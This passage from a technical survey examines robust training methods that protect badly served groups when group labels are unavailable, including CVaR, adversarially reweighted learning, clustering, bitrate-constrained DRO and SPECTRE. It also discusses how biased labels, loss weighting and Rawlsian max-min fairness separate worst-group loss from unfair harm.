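With more than two possible outcomes, the number of outcomes replaces the 2, and the probability is that of the least likely outcome. With two outcomes, the average on the right is the error rate of the best possible predictor. If that predictor is wrong 10% of the time, the critical share is 20%. For any α of 20% or less, a developer who minimizes worst-group risk over all possible groups should then predict a 50% chance for everyone, which helps nobody.

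This result applies to the population from which the data come. It need not hold in a finite training set where no two inputs are identical, because a flexible network can memorize every outcome, but its low training loss is then little evidence of how well it will perform for new people.

#### How much data a small minimum requires

Duchi and Namkoong calculated how accurately a finite sample reveals the robust risk. They use a family of divergences with a parameter k, where k = 2 gives the chi-square divergence, CVaR is the limit as k grows, and a smaller k permits more extreme reweighting. If losses lie between 0 and M, the robust risk on n examples differs from the robust risk in the population, with high probability, by at most a constant times

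M · c² · √(log n) · n^(−1/max(k\*, 2))

where k\* = k/(k − 1), c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), and ρ is the radius of the ball. The constant depends on how high a probability the developer wants, and it is the same for every c of at least 2.

For k of 2 or more, the power of n is −1/2, as it is for an ordinary average, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples. For k = 1.5, the power is −1/3, and halving the error takes about eight times as many. Duchi and Namkoong also prove lower bounds that match these rates in n up to logarithmic factors, so no method could do much better in the worst case. The hardest cases involve a large but rare loss, because the developer has to see it occur before estimating how often it does.

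Protecting smaller groups takes more examples because lowering α raises c. For the smallest chi-square ball that covers every group with a share of at least α, c² equals 1/α. The upper bound on the error is then proportional to 1/(α√n), while the lower bound is proportional to 1/√(αn) when α is small. Cutting α from 20% to 2% therefore multiplies the number of examples needed for the same precision by about ten according to the lower bound, and by about 100 according to the upper bound.

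### Methods that set or soften the minimum

Li and colleagues propose asking people about the trait in a way that hides individual answers. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share β of all answers is "yes", the group's estimated share is

α = 2β − 1/2

No single answer reveals whether a person belongs to the group, but the added noise matters most when the group is small. If the true share is 5%, the standard error is about 2.8 points with 1,000 participants and 0.9 with 10,000. The developer also has to name the trait to ask about it, so this method can't be used to estimate α for a group nobody has thought of.

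Their training method, intrinsic reweighting, addresses the small number of examples that CVaR uses. It finds the worst α fraction and calculates which change to the model would most reduce that fraction's average loss. It then weights every example by how far the same change would reduce its own loss, and gives zero weight to examples that the change would hurt. In symbols, the weight of example i is proportional to

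max(0, ∇F · ∇ℓᵢ)

where ∇F and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients of the worst fraction's loss and of the example's own loss. A minority user whose loss is too low for the worst fraction can thus still get weight, provided that what helps the worst-served users would help that person too.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the worst-off group in their tests. The last column is for a method that used group labels in training.

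| Data set and α | Chi-square | CVaR | Blind Pareto Fairness | Intrinsic reweighting | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 4.78% | 69.7 | 69.9 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Law School, 2.74% | 56.1 | 57.1 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| COMPAS, 9.46% | 47.7 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| CelebA, 7.23% | 45.9 | 64.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |

The two methods that ignore everything outside the tail did worst, which Li and colleagues attribute to the small values of α. The published chi-square radius adds to this problem, because at α = 2.74% its ball includes groups with shares as small as 0.08%. The comparison favors all four label-free methods in one respect, because the researchers computed α from the same recorded traits they used for scoring, so the minimum was exactly right. The comparison also omits average-loss training, so we can't tell whether any of the four improves on ordinary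 practice.

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, in *Federated Fairness without Access to Demographics*, soften the minimum by mixing CVaR with the average loss:

(1 − ε) × CVaR at α + ε × average loss

Setting ε to 1 gives average-loss training, and a value near 0 gives almost pure CVaR. The method is designed for federated learning, in which organizations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server sends out a loss threshold, each hospital reports what fraction of its losses exceed it, and the server adjusts the threshold until the overall fraction equals α. The minimum group share therefore applies to the combined data. A group that makes up 20% of patients at one of 11 equally large hospitals, and is absent from the rest, has a share of only 1.8%.

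Mixing the average loss into the objective keeps the model useful for people outside the tail, but a group's risk can then exceed the objective. If 20% of users have a loss of 0.8 and the rest have a loss of 0.2, then with α = 20% and ε = 0.5 the objective is 0.56, below the minority's 0.8. On synthetic data, Papadaki and colleagues found that a small α combined with an ε near 0 pushed worst-group risk toward that of uniform guessing, as expected from the critical share. They leave the choice of α and ε to policymakers.

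The two 2026 methods by Kim, Jo and Chae don't estimate α from unlabeled data either. In their survival method, the developer must choose α, and must choose other settings using the average of the worst 10% or 5% of validation losses. On breast cancer records with added outliers, the linear version correctly ranked 61.3% of pairs in the worst group with the 10% tail and 60.5% with the 5% tail, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

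The method for tabular models replaces α with estimated groups. It sorts the training examples by outcome, clusters those with similar internal representations, and applies group DRO to the clusters. A cluster can get a large weight whatever its size, but a small group benefits only if the clustering separates its members from everyone else. In the simulation with two 5% minorities, examples from a typical minority case's own group initially received 23% of the model's attention for that case, and 56% after the adaptation.

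### Traits that vary by degree

Age, hearing loss and accent strength have no natural group boundaries. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, point out that drawing boundaries by hand can be arbitrary and can create many small intersectional groups. Their method gives each person a probability of belonging to each of several learned groups. It can use continuous traits such as age, but only if someone has recorded them.

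CVaR doesn't require group boundaries, because it covers every slice of the population that makes up at least a share α of users. How badly a smaller slice at the extreme can fare depends on how suddenly errors rise. Suppose users' accents range evenly from none to very strong, and the error rate rises in proportion from 0 to 40%. CVaR computed from users' error rates is 36% at α = 20% and 39.6% at α = 2%, so even the larger α gives a good idea of how users with the strongest accents fare. Now suppose the error rate is 60% for the 1% of users with the strongest accents and 5% for everyone else. CVaR is then 7.8% at α = 20% and 32.5% at α = 2%, both far below 60%.

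Duchi and Namkoong simulated a case in which the relation between inputs and outcome shifted steadily with a hidden trait g. The trait ran from 0 to 1, with low values less common. About 7% of people had a value below 0.1 and about 0.7% a value below 0.01, so the size of the minority depended entirely on the cutoff. The researchers trained on 1,000 examples and chose the divergence and the radius using 100 more from people with g = 0.5. The resulting model did well at g = 0, a value that never occurred in the training data, and its average performance suffered little. Because the relation changed in proportion to the trait, settings that worked at g = 0.5 also worked at g = 0. If the errors had jumped only near g = 0, the 100 extra examples would not have revealed the problem.

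## Telling a badly served group from noisy or difficult data

A high loss shows that a model predicted badly on an example, but not why. The cause may be a badly served group, but it may also be a wrong outcome label, a case that no model could predict, or data that someone planted to mislead the system. Only a badly served group benefits when a training method gives high-loss examples extra weight:

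| Cause of high loss | Example in speech recognition | Effect of extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| A badly served group | An accent with few recordings in the training data | The model gets better at the accent |
| Wrong outcome labels | A transcriber typed the wrong word | The model learns the mistake |
| Unpredictable cases | A passing truck drowned out the word | The model gains nothing, and other examples lose weight |
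| Planted data | Someone uploaded recordings with false transcripts | The model learns what the attacker intended |

Unpredictable cases can fill the worst α fraction, just as mislabeled examples can, even if the model is as good as possible. If 10% of borrowers with a certain credit record default, the best prediction for each of these borrowers is a 10% chance of default. The log loss is then 2.3 for those who default and 0.1 for the others, so the defaulters fill the worst α fraction.

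The inputs and outcomes are not always enough to tell a badly served group from noise either. Suppose a model predicts from a list of symptoms whether a patient needs treatment. At one hospital, clerks recorded a random 10% of the outcomes wrongly. At another, every outcome is correct, but 10% of patients have a condition that reverses what the symptoms mean. If the two data sets are otherwise alike, they contain the same symptoms and outcomes in the same proportions. The exceptions at the first hospital are errors the model should ignore, but those at the second are patients for whom it is wrong every time. No method that uses only symptoms and outcomes can distinguish the two hospitals, so any method for separating groups from noise has to assume something about what a group looks like.

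A badly served group can also have noisy data. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studied recordings from a commercial voice assistant, each transcribed separately by three people. For the speakers whose voices gave the recognizer the lowest confidence scores, all three transcripts differed in 16.7% of recordings, compared with 11.8% for other speakers. The worst-served speakers may therefore also have the least reliable labels, and a method that discounts the highest losses as probable outliers could discount those speakers. To prepare one test set, the researchers removed the 3.9% of recordings with the lowest confidence because these were typically noise. A developer without group labels can't tell how many badly served speakers such a step removes.

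### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti and colleagues assume that a badly served group occupies a recognizable region of the data. They call a group computationally identifiable if some function in a given family, taking the inputs x and the outcome label y, returns 1 for all its members and 0 for everyone else. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), gives extra weight to regions with high loss instead of to individual high-loss examples.

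The method alternates between training two models. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary takes each example's inputs and outcome label and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. One step adjusts the adversary to raise the learner's weighted loss, and the next adjusts the learner to lower it. With n examples, the weight of example i is

λᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The 1 keeps every example in the training. Dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising the weighted loss just by raising every weight. The weights always average 2, so half of the total weight is spread evenly over the data and the adversary distributes the other half. If f is 0.9 for each of 20 minority users and 0.1 for each of 80 majority users, their weights are about 4.5 and 1.4, and the minority's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 45%.

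The formula also implies a ceiling on group risk. Divided by n, the weighted loss is the average loss R plus a second average in which each example counts in proportion to f. If the adversary can output values near 1 for a group and near 0 for everyone else, that second average can come as close as one likes to the group's risk. So if J is the highest weighted loss per example that any permitted adversary could reach,

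R_k ≤ J − R

for every identifiable group k. No minimum share appears, so the developer does not have to choose α, although the loss of a very small group remains hard to estimate from limited data.

Dropping the minimum share also removes a defense against planted data. CVaR at α = 20% limits each example to five times its ordinary weight, so false recordings that make up 1% of the data can get at most 5% of the weight. If they all contain the same background hum and ARL's adversary can detect it, ARL could give them about half the weight.

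The adversary computes each example's weight from its inputs and outcome label, not from its loss, so raising the weight of a high-loss example also raises the weight of similar examples. A sufficiently flexible adversary could still single out individual records, and ARL would then give outliers high weight, much as unrestricted DRO does. Lahoti and colleagues used a linear adversary, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs and the outcome label to a number between 0 and 1. It worked best on their small data sets.

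Even a linear adversary can find some label noise, because the outcome label is one of its inputs. A person whose record strongly suggests a low income but whose label is "high earner" stands out whether or not the label is correct.

### How ARL performed on three data sets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on the Adult (census), LSAC (law school admissions) and COMPAS (criminal records) data sets. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only to score the results, not to choose settings.

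The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group, averaged over ten runs. "DRO" is the chi-square method of Hashimoto and colleagues with its threshold set as they recommend, and the next column shows the same method with the threshold chosen for the best overall AUC. The last two columns show how often a linear model correctly guessed a person's race or sex from the remaining inputs and the outcome label.

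| Data set | Average-loss training | DRO | DRO, chosen by AUC | ARL | Race guessed correctly | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 90% | 84% |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 94% | 58% |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 61% | 78% |

ARL raised the worst group's AUC by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, but lowered it by 1.6 on COMPAS. Its largest gain was on the smallest group in Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. DRO did much worse than average-loss training on LSAC and COMPAS, even with the better threshold. On LSAC it reduced the overall AUC from 0.813 to 0.662, so it made predictions worse overall rather than only shifting accuracy between people.

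The last two columns are weak support for the premise of Lahoti and colleagues, who cite them because ARL helped on the two data sets where the linear model guessed race well. Black people make up about 9.6% of Adult, so a model that always guessed "not Black" would also be right about 90% of the time. ARL helped a little on LSAC, where the linear model guessed sex correctly only 58% of the time, but did not help on COMPAS, where the model guessed sex correctly 78% of the time.

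Lahoti and colleagues point to noisy outcome labels as another possible reason for the result on COMPAS. Barrainkua and colleagues trained a separate model on each racial group in COMPAS and found that most of these models still predicted poorly. If a model can't do well on a group even when trained only on that group, giving the group more weight in a shared model is unlikely to help. The obstacle would then be unpredictable outcomes or missing inputs, rather than failure to find the group.

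ARL's weights on Adult also suggest that part of its benefit had little to do with user groups. Misclassified people got high weights, as intended, but so did high earners whom the learner classified correctly. High earners make up only 23% of the data, so the adversary was partly correcting an imbalance between outcomes. ARL also did better on the worst group than a method that used everyone's race and sex to give more weight to people from small groups (0.881 against 0.876 on Adult, and 0.798 against 0.772 on LSAC), so a group's size is a poor guide to how much help its members need.

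To test the effect of noise, Lahoti and colleagues switched the outcome labels of a random fraction of Adult's training examples and measured AUC for women on clean test data. They set DRO's minimum share at 20%. ARL and DRO did about equally well with up to 20% of labels wrong, but DRO's AUC fell sharply above that level. This threshold makes sense because wrong labels can fill the entire worst fraction once they exceed the minimum share. ARL was also sensitive to wrong labels, but less so. In a separate test, the researchers varied women's share of the training data from 10% to 90%, and ARL did better than DRO and average-loss training at every share.

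### Clusters in place of recorded groups

Another way to restrict the candidate groups is to cluster similar examples and apply group DRO to the clusters, as Kim, Jo and Chae do for tabular models. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) first trains an ordinary network. Within each outcome class, such as "blond" or "not blond", it clusters examples by the responses of that network's last hidden layer, then trains a second network with the clusters as its groups.

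They argue that a badly served group must leave some trace in those responses. The network's prediction depends only on the responses, so two groups within an outcome class that had the same distribution of responses would have the same error rate. A gap in error therefore means the groups' responses differ, though the difference may be too small for a clustering program to detect.

Standard clustering programs often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these tended to be the rare groups with high error. The researchers therefore split the data into more clusters than their automatic criterion selected, then discarded those that looked spurious.

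On the CelebA portraits, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO with the true groups. In the cluster that best matched blond men, only 14% of the images showed blond men. Clustering the output of a large pretrained image model instead raised that proportion to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. But this approach did worse than the original method on the other data sets, so a developer can't assume that a stronger general-purpose model will find the groups that matter.

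The method also found a group that nobody had labeled. In a skin lesion dataset, about half of the benign images contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the clustering split the benign images without patches into distinct clusters. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. An average-loss model had an AUC of 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy.

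Finding these difficult cases did not lead to a better model. The AUC on them was 0.876 after training on the clusters and 0.875 after group DRO with the true labels. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish "inherent hardness", a limit on how well any model can serve a group, from errors that arise because a group is rare. Robust training can correct only the errors caused by rarity. The clusters were still useful as a warning, because a hospital that set its screening threshold using the overall AUC would miss more cancers than it expected among the difficult cases.

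### Limiting the complexity of a group

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) assumes that, within each outcome class, a simple rule separates the group from everyone else, such as whether a photograph has a land or water background. As in ARL, an adversary assigns the weights, but the developer now penalizes it for complexity. It takes the features the learner has extracted from an example, along with the outcome label, and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to maximize

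E[(ℓ − η) · w(x, y)] − β · (complexity of w)

Here η is a loss threshold and β sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty and an unlimited adversary, w would be 1 for every loss above η and 0 for every loss below it, as in CVaR. With a penalty, the adversary has to use a simpler rule, even if it includes some low losses and misses some high ones. One version uses a linear adversary and measures complexity by the size of its coefficients. The other limits how much information about the example can reach the adversary's output. The paper also proves that a tighter limit reduces the error in estimating the worst-case risk from a finite sample.

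The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on the bird photographs, the celebrity portraits and a set of online comments. The Just Train Twice method retrains with more weight on the examples an earlier model got wrong.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Balancing the outcome classes | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
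| Just Train Twice | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO, linear version | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The penalty greatly improved on CVaR, but giving the rarer outcome more weight did nearly as well on all three datasets, without looking for groups. In CelebA, the worst group is blond men and blond hair is the rarer outcome, so balancing the outcomes helps them. Other unrecorded groups may not be concentrated in a rarer outcome, so balancing may not help them. The bitrate-constrained method also relied on some group labels in the validation data to choose its settings.

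The method's advantage was clearer with noisy labels. When the researchers randomly switched some of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, bitrate-constrained DRO did much better on the worst group than Just Train Twice, which had roughly matched it on clean data. The 10% of examples with the highest weights also contained a higher proportion of true minority examples than with CVaR, and this advantage nearly disappeared as the researchers relaxed the penalty.

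This protection works only if the limit is tight enough. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that if the adversary can still separate the mislabeled examples cleanly, the learner will memorize their wrong labels. The assumption of a simple rule suits Waterbirds especially well, because its creators built the groups by pasting birds onto two kinds of background. On satellite images, where the groups were regions of the world and the test images came from later years, the linear version did no better than average-loss training, with worst-region accuracy of 32.3% against 32.4%.

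### Keeping averages close to the data

SPECTRE, the method of Barrainkua and colleagues that limits how far the averages of certain features can move, restricts the worst case without an adversary that assigns weights. It converts each person's inputs into several hundred waves, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), with the frequencies ω drawn at random. Low frequencies capture broad patterns and high frequencies capture fine detail, including noise. The worst-case distribution Q must then satisfy, for each feature Φ and each outcome label,

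|average of Φ under Q − average of Φ in the data| ≤ λ₀ · √(variance of Φ / N)

where N is the number of examples. The square root is the standard error of the average, so λ₀ = 1 lets each average move by one standard error. A few outliers can't take over the worst case, because putting most of the weight on them would move the averages too far.

The same limit usually rules out a population made up entirely of one minority. With 10,000 examples and λ₀ = 1, each average can move by only 0.01 standard deviations, and most groups differ from the whole population by more than that. Unlike CVaR, which is an upper limit on the error of any sufficiently large group, SPECTRE's worst-case error can therefore be lower than a group's actual error. Barrainkua and colleagues can calculate a range for a particular group's error only if they have group labels for part of the data.

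The case for SPECTRE therefore rests on its experimental results. In the census data from 20 states, it raised accuracy on the worst-served groups by as much as 20 to 40 points, while overall accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The paper gives detailed results by race for seven tasks, each predicting employment or income in one state. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with SPECTRE's settings chosen by overall accuracy:

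| State and task | People in smallest group | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DRO | ARL | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, employment | 1 | 41.9 | 46.6 | 25.1 | 31.7 | 66.1 |
| Rhode Island, income | 1 | 61.9 | 59.1 | 6.7 | 66.3 | 73.3 |
| Vermont, income | 2 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 16.6 | 32.4 | 67.1 |
| Montana, income | 3 | 51.0 | 15.2 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Connecticut, employment | 8 | 41.2 | 58.0 | 13.4 | 35.0 | 62.7 |
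| Michigan, employment | 21 | 61.0 | 65.6 | 38.5 | 51.7 | 64.5 |
| Oregon, employment | 21 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 36.6 | 60.4 | 69.9 |

SPECTRE's largest gains came in the four states where the smallest group had one to three people. There it beat the better of two ordinary methods, logistic regression and XGBoost, by 11 to 25 points. In Michigan and Oregon, where the smallest group had 21 people, the differences were −1.1 and +2.1 points. Accuracy for a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so the largest gains may reflect the predictions for a few people. XGBoost's result in Montana had a standard deviation of 30 points across ten random splits of the data.

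ARL did worse than both ordinary methods in five of the seven tasks, which casts doubt on whether its gains on Adult and LSAC carry over to other data. DRO did worse than both in all seven, with an overall accuracy of 47% to 56%, about the same as a coin toss. The critical share, the group size below which guessing becomes optimal, probably explains this. XGBoost was wrong about 21% of the time on these tasks. If no model could do much better, the critical share would be about 42%, and a method that protects every possible group smaller than that should end up giving each outcome a 50% chance. If so, DRO failed mainly because of unpredictable cases, and cleaning up the labels would not have prevented this.

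Results also depend on how finely the evaluators divide people. On 1,000 German credit records, ARL classified 60.9% of the worst group correctly and SPECTRE 62.9% when the groups combined gender and marital status. When Barrainkua and colleagues also divided people by age, the figures fell to 20.0% and 44.1%.

### Grouping speakers by voice

Speech recognition teams have used clusters of similar voices in place of accent labels. Clustering speaker embeddings can find groups that nobody has named. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes how a voice sounds, usually produced by a network trained to tell speakers apart.

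Dheram and colleagues at Amazon computed an embedding from the wake word that starts each request, averaged each speaker's embeddings and sorted the speakers into 50 clusters. They ranked the clusters by the speech recognizer's average confidence in its transcripts, a measure that needs no human transcription, and treated the lowest 10% as the badly served cohort. For comparison, they used US census data to find ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one demographic category, and chose the category with the largest gap in confidence.

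| Way of finding the cohort | Share of the population | Word error rate relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP codes | 0.8% | 41.7% higher |
| Voice clusters | 10% | 65.0% higher |

The gap was larger for the voice clusters, which also covered over ten times as many people. But the two figures come from different test sets, and the researchers chose the clusters because the recognizer had low confidence in them, so they were bound to find some gap. The result shows that poor performance is concentrated in certain kinds of voice, a pattern that randomly scattered transcription errors would not produce.

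They tested remedies only for the ZIP code cohort. Giving the recognizer each speaker's cohort label reduced the cohort's word error rate by 10% but raised everyone else's by 1.6%. Adding machine-transcribed recordings from the cohort, which raised its share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, reduced its error rate by 5%. Combining the two did slightly worse than the cohort label alone.

Veliche and Fung (2023), in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through Unsupervised Clustering*, used clusters to train a speech recognizer at Meta. They cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces and sorted them into 50 clusters by speaker embedding. During training, the recognizer received each piece's cluster number as an extra input, with "unknown" in its place for 10% of examples. In use it always received "unknown", so the system did not have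 to analyze users' voices to assign a cluster. Like the cohort label in the Amazon tests, the cluster number is only an extra input and gives no group extra weight.

The researchers tested it on voice commands from 867 people who had been asked about their accent and background. The table shows word error rates for some of the groups:

| Group | Without clusters | With clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers from outside the US | 11.16% | 10.36% |
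| Native speakers from the southern US | 7.42% | 6.86% |
| Non-native speakers | 8.52% | 8.44% |
| Black or African American | 8.65% | 8.31% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.70% | 8.34% |
| South Asian | 8.66% | 8.62% |
| White | 6.15% | 5.79% |

Every group improved, but by very different amounts. Among accents, the worst-served group's error fell by 0.8 points. Among ethnic groups, Southeast Asian speakers improved, but South Asian speakers barely did and became the worst served, so the highest error fell by only 0.08 points. The gap between South Asian and White speakers widened from 2.5 points to 2.8.

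The clusters followed gender most closely, and also separated non-native speakers from native speakers outside the US. They did not follow ethnicity or US region well. But a group that was easy to identify did not necessarily benefit. Non-native speakers were acoustically distinct, yet their error rate fell by less than 1% of its original value.

### What a restriction leaves out

Restricting the candidate groups reduces the influence of noise, but a group that the restriction can't describe loses its protection. Some groups, however, don't need a matching function or cluster. If a group's inputs and outcome labels have exactly the same distribution as everyone else's, it has the same risk as everyone else. And if a group consists of several parts that the method can identify separately, its risk can't be higher than that of its worst-served part, so an upper limit on every part's risk also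 holds for the whole group.

Developers risk missing a group when its members differ from other users in the data only slightly or in complicated ways. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of users, and the model misclassifies 30% of the minority and 5% of the majority. If the developer treated everyone the model misclassified as a minority member, 60% of those people would belong to the minority, but the developer would have found only 30% of the minority. To find the rest, the developer needs inputs that distinguish the two groups even when the model's prediction is correct.

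The patients whose symptoms mean the opposite of what they usually mean are the hardest case. A method that assumes groups follow simple rules might treat them as noise and leave the model wrong about all of them. An unrestricted method with α = 10% could protect them only by having the model predict a 50% chance of needing treatment for every patient, because they have the same symptoms as everyone else. Neither method helps until someone records an input, such as the result of a test for the condition, that distinguishes these patients from the rest.

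A developer can't avoid the choice by making the adversary very flexible. Lahoti and colleagues note that a more flexible adversary can find smaller regions of error but is more likely to fit outliers, and relaxing the penalty in bitrate-constrained DRO brought back much of CVaR's behavior. The kind of data matters as much as the flexibility. Clustering by voice may group speakers with an unusual accent, but it is unlikely to separate out people who speak with a common accent and use dialect words that were rare in the recognizer's training data. They could be a large group with a high error rate and still be spread across all 50 clusters.

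## Where worst-group loss and unfair harm come apart

A developer who finds the worst-served group and lowers its loss has not necessarily made the system less biased. The argument from a lower loss to less unfair harm needs four premises:

- The training lowers the highest average loss of any sufficiently large group.
- The outcome label records what the system should predict.
- The loss counts each error in proportion to the harm it does.
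- The group with the highest loss has a claim to protection.

Small groups and noisy data mainly threaten the premise about training. The other three can fail even when the training works perfectly.

### When the outcome label is wrong

US health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients for programs that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race. It scored patients by predicting their medical costs for the year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The hospital automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3%.

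The scores predicted cost roughly accurately for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this gap, including poor access to transport, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Using cost to measure need consistently made Black patients' needs look smaller, whereas random label noise would have distorted the apparent needs of both races alike.

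Worst-group training on the same label would leave the bias in place and could make it worse. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the White patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $8,200 (illustrative figures). A model that predicts both costs exactly has zero loss for each group, so no training method can reduce its loss further, but it ranks the Black patient as less in need. A model that predicts $9,100 for both ranks them equally, but worst-group training would select the exact model because the equal predictions are each wrong by $900. If Black patients' costs were harder to predict, worst-group training would give those patients more weight, which would bring their predictions closer to what hospitals spend on them, not to what they need.

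To measure the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They replaced the healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute that increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the researchers tested new labels separately and found a smaller effect. They trained three models in the same way on different labels, and compared the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

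| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share and identified more of the illness, though less of the cost.

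The algorithm's manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Under the original label, Black patients in the manufacturer's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Neither version used race as an input, so a developer without records of users' groups could make the same change. However, the researchers needed records of race to discover the bias and measure the improvement.

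Similar problems can affect other labels. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects which groups the police watch most closely, and that supervisors' ratings of employees can reflect the supervisors' own biases.

### When the loss counts the wrong errors

A correct label still leaves open how much each error should count. Consider a lender that decides on 1,000 applications from each of two groups (the figures are illustrative):

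| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 100 |
| Wrongful approvals | 100 | 0 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 0% | 12.5% |

Both groups have the same error rate, so the model satisfies parity and worst-group training favors neither. But the errors in group 2 are all loans denied to people who would have repaid them, while the errors in group 1 are all loans granted to people who will default.

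The developer can give the two kinds of error different costs:

R_k = c_refusal × (share of group k wrongly refused) + c_approval × (share of group k wrongly approved)

If a wrongful refusal has a weight of 5 and a wrongful approval has a weight of 1, the risks are 0.1 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. A lender worried about defaults might reverse the weights, which would make group 1 the worst off. Worst-group training would then push the model to refuse more people. The choice of weights therefore determines which group the training protects. The lender also can't count its wrongful refusals, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

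In cancer screening, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1% of people have a cancer, a model that never predicts it is more than 99% accurate. If the cancer is equally rare in every group, this model's worst-group error is also below 1%. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in White patients. Reclassifying the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk" would find more of those cancers but lower accuracy by causing more false alarms. A change that helps the worst-served group can therefore raise its error rate. They propose setting a minimum for each group, such as a minimum share of cancers found, but a developer can check this only for recorded groups.

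A group can also benefit more than its training loss indicates. Hashimoto and colleagues tested an autocomplete system on people typing tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect in their study. Robust training improved these users' satisfaction more than the researchers expected. The users' comments suggested that they cared more about correct completions of slang than of common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

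### Whether the worst-off group has a claim

The case for helping the group with the highest loss comes from Rawls. He asked what principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes his answer, the difference principle, as an application of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Hashimoto and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by treating accuracy as a resource to distribute among users. They also cite Rawls's argument that such a distribution is stable because minorities have reason to accept it.

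*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) notes that Rawls ranks basic rights and liberties above fair equality of opportunity. An automated system could therefore satisfy a fairness standard and still be unjust, for example by violating applicants' freedom of speech. A low worst-group loss is not evidence that a system respects such rights.

#### Objections to max-min

Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their method inherits the objections to Rawls and cite three. J. E. J. Altham objected that the difference principle protects an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals. This objection is especially strong when groups are unrecorded, because the method's worst-off group is whoever has the highest losses. In the census data that Martinez and colleagues examined, high earners were overrepresented in that group and Black people were underrepresented.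 High earners may have high losses because their incomes are hard to predict, but that does not obviously entitle them to priority.

Dennis Mueller and colleagues objected to the principle's extreme aversion to risk. Suppose that 1% of users belong to a minority and that the developer can choose between two models:

| Model | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 30% |
| E | 28% | 29% |

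Max-min fairness selects model E. If 10,000 users each make one query, model E makes one fewer error than model D for the minority and 2,277 more for the majority. Someone behind the veil of ignorance would have a 99% chance of belonging to the majority, and might reasonably prefer model D.

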